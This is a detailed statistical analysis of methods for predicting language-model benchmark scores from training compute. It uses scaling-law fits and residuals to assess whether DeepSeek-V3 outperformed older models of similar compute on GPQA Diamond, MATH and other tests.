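The floor is the score from guessing and the ceiling is usually 100%. If p is the fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling that a model has covered, the formula multiplies the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by the same factor for each tenfold increase in compute, which produces the S-shape. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* traces the use of this curve for benchmark scores to work by Lukas Finnveden in 2020 and David Owen in 2024.

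The table compares the two shapes on an invented test with four options per question. For each tenfold increase in compute, the line gains 10 points and the S-curve doubles the odds.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 10% | 27% |
| 10^23 | 30% | 33% |
| 10^24 | 40% | 40% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 50% |
| 10^27 | 70% | 75% |
| 10^31 | 110% | 98% |

At DeepSeek-V3's compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, these two curves are less than half a point apart. Fits to real data won't agree this well, because both shapes have to fit the same scattered scores. A cluster of small models near 25%, for example, flattens a straight line but hardly affects the upper part of an S-curve. Still, the choice of shape should matter less for V3 than for a model at the edge of the data.

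Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested how well S-curves predict the scores of later models. They used 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on six benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first from a curve fitted to all the earlier groups. The typical miss was 10.2 points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

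That is a large error for judging a single model. If the errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, about one model in 20 would miss its prediction by more than 20 points, and a 10-point miss would not be unusual. The figure is an average over six benchmarks, so the typical error on any one of them could be smaller or larger.

Before fitting, Pimpale and colleagues also replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same loss, according to a published scaling law. This corrects for overtraining, which means training a small model on more text than is optimal for its compute. Developers often do this because a small model is cheaper to run, but it gives a higher loss than the same compute could have achieved.

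For DeepSeek-V3, the adjustment would probably lower the prediction. The usual estimate of the optimum is about 20 training tokens per parameter. V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter and Llama 3.1 405B on 39, so the adjustment would reduce V3's compute more and increase its residual. However, the scaling law describes dense models, and it is unclear which parameter count to use for a mixture-of-experts model like V3.

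### Extrapolating from a developer's small runs

A developer can avoid much of the scatter between companies by training small models with the same architecture and data as the planned large one. Meta used this approach in its two-step forecast for Llama 3. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure and its errors more fully in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*.

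They trained 16 small "ladder" models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. On each benchmark, they measured the task loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Then they fitted two formulas:

task loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

accuracy = b + a ÷ (1 + e^−k(task loss − L₀))

In the first formula, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first two terms shrink as the model and the training text grow, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In the second formula, accuracy rises along an S-curve as task loss falls. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers estimated separately for each benchmark.

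To make a forecast, they put a large model's size and token count into the first formula, then put the resulting loss into the second. They did this for two versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version had 13 billion parameters and took about 200 times as much compute to train as the largest ladder model.

| Benchmark | Predicted for the 13-billion model | Measured | Error (points) |
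|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% | 11.1 |

On four of the eight benchmarks, the forecasts for both OLMo models were within about 2 points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. The forecasts were worst on the two ARC tests of school science questions, where the first formula gave too high a loss and the second gave too low an accuracy for that loss, so the errors added up. Even a developer that controls the data, the architecture and the testing can therefore underpredict its own model's score by 11 points.

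*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* proposes skipping the loss. Krajewski and colleagues, the Apple researchers who wrote it, fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log(Q) = A ÷ C^α

C is the training compute and Q is the accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q = (accuracy − guessing score) ÷ (1 − guessing score)

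This formula also produces an S-shaped curve. If α were 0.3, a tenfold increase in compute would halve −log(Q), which is the same as taking the square root of Q. Starting from 6%, successive tenfold increases would give 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their own runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. In a comparison on their own models, two-step forecasts had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. The two-step curves often fitted the small models well but still mispredicted the large ones.

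By contrast, Bhagia and colleagues found that predicting task loss first worked better than a one-step forecast on MMLU and HellaSwag, the tests they cared about most. They extrapolated much further than the Apple researchers and used different models, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

A third version deals with the mix of easy and hard questions in a benchmark. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, start by running small models many times on each question to see how the share of correct answers grows with model size. They group questions with similar growth and fit each group separately:

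accuracy = g + (1 − g) × e^(−a × C^(−b) − c)

Here g is the guessing score and c allows for a ceiling below 100%. When both are zero, this is the Apple formula. The method discards groups that do not improve predictably, forecasts the rest, and uses existing models to convert the result into a score for the whole test. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the average error over eight benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, was 1.36 points.

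These successes come from careful forecasts on selected tests. The Apple paper cites *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* by Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) among works that describe benchmark forecasts as noisy and unreliable. The reported averages also look better than performance on an arbitrary test would, because they leave out some results. Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks on which their ladder models did not improve steadily with scale. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too erratic. GPQA Diamond is therefore hard to forecast from small models, many of which do little better than guessing on it.

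An outsider cannot use any of these formulas for DeepSeek-V3, because their constants apply to only one training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained a second set of models on C4, which is ordinary web text, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics. These models still improved predictably on general questions, but they did no better than chance on code and mathematics, so constants from one set would give badly wrong forecasts for the other. The researchers also did not test mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.

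An outsider also cannot reuse only the step from loss to accuracy, because Xu and colleagues found that models with equal training loss can have different accuracy. On a Chinese-language exam benchmark, smaller models outscored larger ones at the same loss. Accuracy at a given loss also depended on the schedule for adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

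A proper ladder for V3 would require DeepSeek's training text as well as its published architecture, and DeepSeek has not released the text. Even a perfect ladder would not show whether V3 was more efficient than other companies' models, because any advantage in DeepSeek's data or methods would already be present in the small models, and the forecast would include it. A small residual would mean only that the final run had gone as planned.

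### Giving each model family its own efficiency

Observational scaling laws are meant to combine the wide coverage of a single curve with the accuracy of a developer's own forecast. Ruan and colleagues, who proposed them, assume that models differ in a few general abilities and that each model family, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, converts compute into those abilities at its own rate.

The first step uses only benchmark scores. The researchers collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests and applied principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component was roughly a weighted average of all the tests and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly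 coding. Together, the three explained about 97%.

The second step relates these abilities to compute within each family, and the third relates them to the benchmark of interest:

ability = θ × log(training compute) + ν

score = S-curve(β × ability + α)

The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for all. With three components, ability, θ, ν and β are each lists of three numbers. If one family reaches a given ability with 10^23 FLOP and another with 10^24, the method predicts the same score for both at that ability. Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which accounted for more than 90% of its variation.

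These formulas can also express a model's ability as the number of FLOP that a reference family would have needed to match it. Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 as the reference family. The compute-equivalent residual is similar, but its reference is a curve through many families.

The researchers tested the method by fitting it to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used for the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. On tasks whose scores had seemed to jump suddenly as models grew, the method was far more accurate than a curve fitted to compute alone. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up on the tasks for which they show results.

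But most of these predictions start from a new model's scores on other tests, and those scores are unavailable until the model exists. Someone predicting V3's GPQA Diamond score this way would first need its results on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. The prediction could show whether V3's GPQA Diamond score was out of line with its general ability, perhaps because of tuning for that test, but not what score to expect from its compute.

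Predicting V3's scores from compute requires θ and ν for its model family, but neither has been estimated for a new training recipe. Estimating them requires at least two models of different sizes trained in the same way. DeepSeek's earlier models are a possible substitute, but the company changed its data and methods between versions. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency can vary even within a family and that their method does not account for this. Using Llama's constants instead would assume that DeepSeek was as efficient as Meta, which is one of the things a residual is meant to test.

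Pimpale and colleagues argue more generally that predictions from compute based on existing model families will underestimate later families because of algorithmic progress. They propose predicting from the release date instead, since it reflects both better methods and larger budgets. Their comparison uses only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had outscored. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in points.

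| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |

The Chatbot Arena rating reflects which of two models' answers users prefer. Release date did better when it was used to predict the score through one of these measures of general ability, but slightly worse when it was used to predict the score directly. This gives the objection some support, but the test is small because there are few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. The test also used one line for all model families, so it did not directly evaluate a method that gives each family its own constants.

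A prediction based on release date would be of little use for V3, because it gives every leading model of December 2024 the same expected score regardless of how much compute the model used. A model could match that prediction exactly with a tenth of the usual compute.

### The average model and the best model

An ordinary regression predicts the average score at a given compute. Leading developers usually aim to do better than average, so a positive residual may show only that a model came from a capable company. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the scores of the best models at that compute.

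In the invented example from earlier, the fit predicted 40% for a model that scored 50%, and the older models' residuals had a standard deviation of about 6 points. If those residuals follow a bell curve, 98% of models with the same compute will score below about 52%. The new model scored 10 points above the average for its compute, but about 2 points too low to be in the top 2%.

Zhang and colleagues call this upper level the capability boundary. They don't use the single best score, because it depends on how many models people have trained and could be set by one model tuned for the test. The boundary is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, like the one used for ordinary regression, but they fit it differently.

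Quantile regression fits the boundary curve so that about 98% of the models lie below it. Unlike ordinary regression, which penalizes misses equally in either direction, it adds a penalty of 0.98 for each point a model lies above the curve and 0.02 for each point a model lies below it. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the total penalty if more than 2% of the models lie above it, and increases the penalty if fewer than 2% do.

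To test whether the boundary holds over time, Zhang and colleagues divided models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and measured the share of models from the next period that fell below it. That share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and two reasoning benchmarks.

A coverage error of −2 points means that 4% of the new models exceeded the boundary, twice the intended 2%. It doesn't measure how far above the boundary they were. Across all six benchmarks and three tests on later periods, the S-curve's absolute coverage error averaged 2.2 points. A flat line that ignored compute averaged 3.6 points, so knowing the compute improved coverage only moderately.

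The boundary moved most in mathematics, so a boundary for mathematics is of little use without a date. On MATH Level 5, more models exceeded the curve fitted to the earliest period than the fit was meant to allow. Some models released after the leaderboard closed in March 2025 also exceeded it. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data, which run to 2026. On MMLU-Pro, they estimated a rise from 15% to 52%.

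The researchers also fitted boundaries to Epoch AI's data, which include closed models. GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, but MATH Level 5 scores did not. GPQA Diamond is therefore the better test of whether V3 did well for its compute.

### Where the boundary puts DeepSeek-V3

Zhang and colleagues give boundary values for a model with 10^24 FLOP, about a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute. They do not give the constants of the curves, so we cannot calculate the values at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Instead, we calculated how steeply each boundary would have to rise to reach V3's score. The last column of the table gives this slope, which is the gap divided by 0.52, the base-10 logarithm of 3.3.

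| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | Gap (points) | Rise needed per tenfold compute (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, base model | 56.3% | 64.4% | 8.1 | 16 |
| MMLU-Pro, chat model | 56.3% | 75.9% | 19.6 | 38 |
| GPQA | 42.4% | 57% | 14.6 | 28 |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | 65% | 11.1 | 21 |

If the GPQA boundary rose by 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, as our line through Epoch AI's older models does, it would reach about 48% at V3's compute, 9 points below V3's score. V3 would then have done better than almost all models with similar compute, not just the average one.

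This comparison is weak evidence, mainly because the tests differ. The leaderboard uses its own protocol for GPQA, while V3's 57% comes from Epoch AI's test on GPQA Diamond. The two MMLU-Pro rows show how much post-training and testing conditions can affect a score.

The models used to fit the boundary also differ from V3. By our count of the base models that Zhang and colleagues list, only about 5% of the leaderboard entries were built on a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and all the listed base models are dense. Variants of Llama 3 8B make up nearly a quarter of the entries. Near V3's compute, the boundary depends on variants of a few base models, such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. Individuals with far fewer resources for post-training than DeepSeek made many of these variants. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise the boundary without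 more compute.

The values at 10^24 FLOP come from a single fit to all periods, which includes models from the first months of 2025. A fit to models released through December 2024 might give a lower boundary, especially in mathematics, and V3 would then exceed it by a wider margin.

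## What would models released before 2025 have predicted?

A straight line fitted to 20 older models predicts that a model with DeepSeek-V3's compute will score about 34% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI measured 57%, so the residual is +23 points. We calculated these and all the fits and residuals below from Epoch AI's public table. For mixture-of-experts models, the fits use compute based on active parameters, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3.

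The residual stays between 19 and 25 points under every reasonable variation we tried. The compute-equivalent residual is far less stable, ranging from about 30 to more than 100,000, so no single value is very reliable.

### Models with about the same compute

The simplest check is to compare V3 with models that used similar compute, without fitting a curve. Three models in Epoch AI's table used slightly less compute than V3. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B used 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 38%. DBRX, a mixture-of-experts model from Databricks, used 2.6 × 10^24 and scored 30%. Google's Gemma 2 27B used 2.1 × 10^24 and scored 35%. They averaged 34%, and V3 beat the best of them by 19 points.

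Widening the search to the eight models in the table that used between a third of V3's compute and three times as much doesn't change much. Their average score is 37%, and the highest is 45%, from Llama 3.1 70B, which used more than twice V3's compute.

Qwen2.5-32B, which is not in this table, is a closer match. Alibaba released it in September 2024, and it scores 46% in a later table from Epoch AI. Epoch AI lists 18 trillion training tokens for the 72-billion-parameter version. If the 32-billion version was trained on the same text, the standard formula gives 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly V3's compute. V3 leads this model by 11 points, about half its lead over the earlier group.

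### The straight-line fit

The older table has GPQA Diamond scores for 48 models, all released before V3, but compute estimates for only 20 of them. The last column below shows how far each of the 20 lies above or below the fitted line.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 × 10^23 | 32% | +7.8 |
| Yi-34B | 6.1 × 10^23 | 16% | −9.8 |
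| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 30% | +3.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 7.3 × 10^23 | 6% | −20.7 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 8.0 × 10^23 | 21% | −6.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.1 × 10^23 | 25% | −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% | +13.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.3 × 10^24 | 29% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 43% | +13.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35% | +3.4 |
| DBRX | 2.6 × 10^24 | 30% | −2.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 38% | +4.7 |
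| Hermes 2 Theta 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 37% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% | +7.1 |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 34% | −5.4 |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 36% | −3.8 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 42% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% | −9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% | +5.8 |

Least squares gives the line:

expected score = 28.1 + 10.8 × log₁₀(training compute ÷ 10^24)

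For V3, the logarithm of 3.3 is 0.52, so the expected score is 28.1 + 10.8 × 0.52 = 33.7%. Epoch AI measured 57%, so the residual is 23.3 points. The residual would be 22.3 points with Artificial Analysis's 56% and 25.4 points with DeepSeek's own 59.1%.

Compute explains only 39% of the variation in the 20 scores (R² = 0.39). The residuals have a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Chance variation in a test score is usually two or three points, so it accounts for little of this scatter. Most of it comes from differences between the models and from some models' trouble with the answer format.

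At V3's compute, the 95% range for the average score is about 30% to 38%. The 95% prediction interval for a single new model is wider, from 16% to 52%, but V3's score of 57% is still above it. V3's residual is also larger than that of any of the 20 models, in either direction. Among those models, DeepSeek-V2 has the largest positive residual, at 13.9 points.

If residuals follow a bell curve, a new model would have less than a 1% chance of landing as far above the line as V3 did. That figure applies to a model picked at random, but people examine V3 because it did so well. If developers release 50 new models, the chance that at least one beats the line by this much is about 30%. Based on this table alone, V3 could plausibly be the luckiest or best of a large batch.

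The table also lacks compute estimates for the five models that scored above 51%: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Gemini 1.5 Pro from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. The fit therefore compares V3 mainly with open-weight models. Some of the five may have used far more compute than V3 and some may have been just as efficient, so the fit cannot show whether V3 beat the most efficient closed models.

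### Does the result depend on a few models?

Three models scored below the 25% expected from guessing: Yi-34B, Yi-1.5-34B and DeepSeek LLM 67B. All three used relatively little compute, so their low scores lower the left end of the fitted line and make it steeper.

Three other models have speculative compute figures. The plausible values for GPT-4 span a factor of five. The estimate for GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is based on someone else's guess that it has 200 billion parameters, and Epoch AI says the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's compute from a report that training cost less than €20 million, assuming a rental price per chip-hour and 30% utilization. All three models lie below the line at its right end, which makes the line flatter.

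We refitted the line leaving out one group at a time, then tried several other variations. The compute-equivalent residuals in the table are for a score of 57%.

| Fit | Models | Points per tenfold compute | Prediction | 95% prediction interval | Residual (points) | Compute-equivalent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 20 | 10.8 | 33.7% | 16–52% | +23.3 | 140 |
| Without the three below chance | 17 | 6.0 | 36.2% | 23–49% | +20.8 | 3,000 |
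| Without the three speculative figures | 17 | 13.9 | 35.4% | 17–54% | +21.6 | 35 |
| Without all six | 14 | 8.9 | 37.6% | 25–50% | +19.4 | 150 |
| Only models with at least 10^24 FLOP | 14 | 3.9 | 37.2% | 24–51% | +19.8 | 120,000 |
| Without DeepSeek's models | 17 | 12.4 | 32.4% | 16–49% | +24.6 | 95 |

The prediction changes by only about five points because V3's compute is near the middle of the data. A least-squares line always passes through the point where both compute and score are average, which for these 20 models is 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP (averaged on the logarithmic scale) and 33.2%. Tilting the line around that point barely changes the prediction for V3, though it moves the ends of the line a lot.

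V3 scored above the upper limit of the interval in every row, even if its true score was 56%. The gap is smallest without the speculative compute figures, when the upper limit is 54%.

Epoch AI reports a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP, but the fit to the 14 models in its table at or above that level gives only 3.9 points, with a standard error of 3.3. Epoch AI's figure may come from a larger dataset, since its text mentions newer models that are not in the table, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. The fit to all 20 models gives 10.8 points, which is close to Epoch AI's figure, but only because the weakest small models steepen the line.

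### Why the compute-equivalent residual is so unstable

With all 20 models, the exponent in the formula for the compute-equivalent residual is 23.3 ÷ 10.8, or about 2.15, and the factor is roughly 140. Without the below-chance models, the exponent is 20.8 ÷ 6.0, or about 3.5, and the factor is 3,000. Excluding those models lowered the residual by a few points, but it also made the slope shallower, which raised the exponent and made the factor about twenty times larger.

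The slope is also the least certain part of the fit. Its 95% range for all 20 models is 4.1 to 17.6 points per tenfold increase. With the prediction held at 34%, the lowest slope in that range gives a factor of more than 500,000, and the highest gives about 20. Choosing a different score for V3 matters less. With DeepSeek's 59.1%, the first three rows of the table would give factors of about 220, 6,700 and 50.

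Errors in the compute estimates make this worse. Random errors spread the models out horizontally without changing their scores, which tends to flatten a fitted line and inflate the factor. This may be one reason the slope rises from 10.8 to 13.9 when the fit leaves out the three speculative figures.

The calculation also extrapolates well past the data. The 20-model line reaches 57% at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 12 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the table. No older model shows whether scores keep rising at the same rate up to that much compute.

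Sanderson and colleagues got their factor of about 11 by comparing V3 directly with Llama 3.1 405B, which avoids the extrapolation. Llama did better on GPQA Diamond than its compute predicted, scoring 5.8 points above the line, and V3 scored another 6 points higher. So a factor of 11 is a reasonable minimum for this test, at least relative to that one model. The larger factors depend on the shape of the curve beyond the data.

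### An S-curve gives nearly the same prediction

We also fitted an S-curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%. In this fit, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 3.5. It predicts 32.5% for V3, with a 95% interval from roughly 14% to 51%, and the residual is 24.5 points.

With the S-curve, the compute-equivalent residual falls from 140 to 33, or to 40 using DeepSeek's score of 59.1%. The S-curve is still fairly flat at V3's compute, where it gains about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. At 57% it gains 23 points per tenfold increase, so it reaches that score with less extra compute than the line does.

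The data are not enough to determine which shape is better, and the choice makes little difference in points. The S-curve's residuals have a standard deviation of 8.7 points, slightly more than the line's 8.4, mainly because a curve with a 25% floor cannot closely fit models that scored below chance. Those scores may understate the models' abilities, so the line's slightly better fit is a weak reason to prefer it.

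### The same models on Epoch AI's newer tests

The later table from Epoch AI lists V3 alongside 16 of the 20 older models, which largely removes the mismatch between V3's test and theirs. It omits DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, GLM-4 and Nemotron-4.

Fifteen of the 16 scores changed by five points or less, and the average change among them was half a point. The exception is Yi-1.5-34B, which rose from 6% to 32%. Such a large jump for the same model suggests that its original score reflected a formatting problem, not its knowledge of science.

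With the newer scores and the same compute figures, the fitted line rises 11.6 points per tenfold increase in compute and predicts 34.4% for V3. The residual is 22.6 points, almost the same as before, so the change of testing system did not cause the prediction error.

The fit is much better, with compute now explaining 62% of the variation and the prediction interval narrowing to 22–47%. V3 scored 10 points above the top of that interval. This also weakens the explanation that V3 is just the best of a large batch, because with these scores the chance that at least one of 50 new models would do this well is about 4%, again assuming that residuals follow a bell curve.

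This fit leaves out DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the two models furthest above the old line, so its interval is too narrow. A partial check is to add the two larger Qwen2.5 models: the 72-billion-parameter version, which scored 49%, and the 32-billion version, using the compute estimated above. This raises the prediction for V3 to 36% and widens the interval to 22–49%, but the residual is still 21 points.

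V3's residual is large compared with those of models from 2023 and early 2024, but Phi-4, which Microsoft released two weeks before V3, also scored far above what its compute would suggest. Its score was 56%, and Epoch AI names it among the recent models that outperform older ones with the same compute.

### MATH Level 5: too much scatter for a verdict

Only 12 older models have both a compute estimate and a MATH Level 5 score.

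| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 × 10^23 | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.3 × 10^24 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10^24 | 23% |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 39% |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
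| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 45% |

Compute explains only 17% of the variation in the 12 scores. Three models trained with nearly the same compute, about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 22%, 39% and 58%. Two of them are successive versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, released three months apart.

The line predicts 29% for V3, and Epoch AI measured 65%. The residual of 36 points is much larger than the one on GPQA Diamond. But the 95% prediction interval runs from −4% to 63%, and because scores can't be negative, the fit would have been compatible with any score from 0% to 63%.

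V3's 65% is just above that interval, but the 61% it might have scored under the older testing system is inside it, so this fit cannot show whether V3 scored higher than predicted.

The slope is 10.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% range from −6 to 27, so these data do not establish that more compute helps on this test. Epoch AI gives a gain of about 17 points and also calls the trend much noisier than the one for GPQA Diamond. The formula's compute-equivalent residual of about 2,400 is meaningless because the slope is so uncertain.

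### Four base models under the same test conditions

The fits above all use chat models, so differences in post-training affect the scores. DeepSeek tested four base models, including V3, with the same software, which allows a comparison without those differences. Four models are too few for a regression, but we can still compare V3 with each of the other three.

| | DeepSeek-V2 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | V3 minus Llama (points) |
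|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | – |
| AGIEval | 57.5% | 75.8% | 60.6% | 79.6% | +19.0 |
| MATH | 43.4% | 54.4% | 49.0% | 61.6% | +12.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.4% | 58.3% | 52.8% | 64.4% | +11.6 |
| HumanEval | 43.3% | 53.0% | 54.9% | 65.2% | +10.3 |
| GSM8K | 81.6% | 88.3% | 83.5% | 89.3% | +5.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 78.8% | 79.8% | 82.9% | 87.5% | +4.6 |
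| MMLU | 78.4% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 87.1% | +2.7 |
| TriviaQA | 80.0% | 71.9% | 82.7% | 82.9% | +0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 87.1% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 88.9% | −0.3 |
| NaturalQuestions | 38.6% | 33.2% | 41.5% | 40.0% | −1.5 |
| RACE-High | 52.6% | 50.3% | 56.8% | 51.3% | −5.5 |

V3 beat Llama, which used more than 11 times as much compute, by the widest margins on exams, mathematics and code. Its lead was largest on AGIEval, which consists of standardized exam questions, some in Chinese. The two models were about level on TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, which test recall of facts, and on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Llama was better on RACE-High, a reading comprehension test.

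V3's advantage over Llama on a given test also depends on how well Llama did. Qwen2.5 72B, trained with about a fifth of Llama's compute, beat it on five of these tests: AGIEval, MATH, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and, narrowly, MMLU. Llama's base model seems to have been weak on those tests for its compute, at least under DeepSeek's test conditions, so V3's lead over it makes V3 look more unusual than it was.

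DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2.5 72B make a better reference, because V3's compute lies between theirs. A straight line through their scores against log compute gives about 55% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on MATH and 49% on HumanEval at V3's compute. V3 scored 9, 12 and 16 points higher. Two models are too few to estimate the scatter, but V3 already had a substantial advantage before post-training.

The same table reports loss as the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text from a collection called the Pile. Llama 3.1 405B needed 0.542 bits, V3 0.548, DeepSeek-V2 0.606 and Qwen2.5 72B 0.638. V3 nearly matched Llama with less than a tenth of the compute. But models from different developers do not follow one common curve from loss to benchmark scores. Qwen2.5 72B had the worst loss of the four and still beat Llama on five benchmarks, and V3 scored higher than Llama on most benchmarks despite a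 slightly worse loss. Even someone who knew V3's loss would have found it hard to predict its large lead in mathematics and code.

### Why the lead on MMLU looks small

V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B by 2.7 points on MMLU and by 11.6 on the harder MMLU-Pro. Part of the difference between these margins is a ceiling effect, because Llama already scored 84.4% on MMLU, which left room for a gain of at most 15.6 points. Llama used 38 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2 and scored only 6 points higher on MMLU.

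The tests are easier to compare by errors than by points. V3 made 17% fewer errors than Llama on MMLU, 25% fewer on MMLU-Pro and MATH, and 35% fewer on GSM8K, where its lead was only 5.8 points. V3's lead on GSM8K is in the middle of the group when measured in points but is the largest when measured by errors. Its lead on MMLU is the smallest by both measures, so the ceiling on scores explains only some of why that lead is small.

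Mistakes in the answer key may explain a little more, since a model loses credit for answering a mislabeled question correctly. DeepSeek also ran MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with corrected labels, and V3 led Llama by 4.9 points on it.

A 3-point residual on a nearly solved test can therefore represent as large an improvement as a 10-point residual on a harder test. This is another reason to judge V3 mainly by GPQA Diamond, where the older models' scores are well below the ceiling. It also makes the average residual across many benchmarks depend heavily on how many of them are easy.

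### DeepSeek's earlier models were already above the line

DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored about 14 points above the 20-model line, further than any other models in the fit. DeepSeek's first large model, a dense 67-billion-parameter model from January 2024, scored 6 points below it. A forecaster who knew this in December 2024 could reasonably have expected V3 to score above the line too.

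The two 14-point residuals are uncertain because the table may not describe the models that Epoch AI tested. Epoch AI accessed them through the API names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-coder". According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" in May and June 2024 and the model behind "deepseek-coder" in June and July. In September, it merged the two models into DeepSeek-V2.5, and both names then pointed to the merged model.

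The June change also affects the compute figure. DeepSeek (2024) said when it announced V2.5 that it had rebuilt V2's chat version on the base model of Coder-V2, which had been trained on more text. The correct compute figure for that version would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10^24, and its residual would be just under 13 points.

DeepSeek's test results suggest that Epoch AI used a late version. DeepSeek reported 35.3% on GPQA Diamond for the original V2 chat model and 41.3% for V2.5. Epoch AI's scores of 42% and 43% are much closer to the V2.5 score, and if Epoch AI ran its tests after the merger, both rows describe the same model. Using Epoch AI's compute estimate for V2.5, 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would reduce the two residuals to about 11 and 12 points. With the score DeepSeek reported, the original V2 was 7 points above the line.

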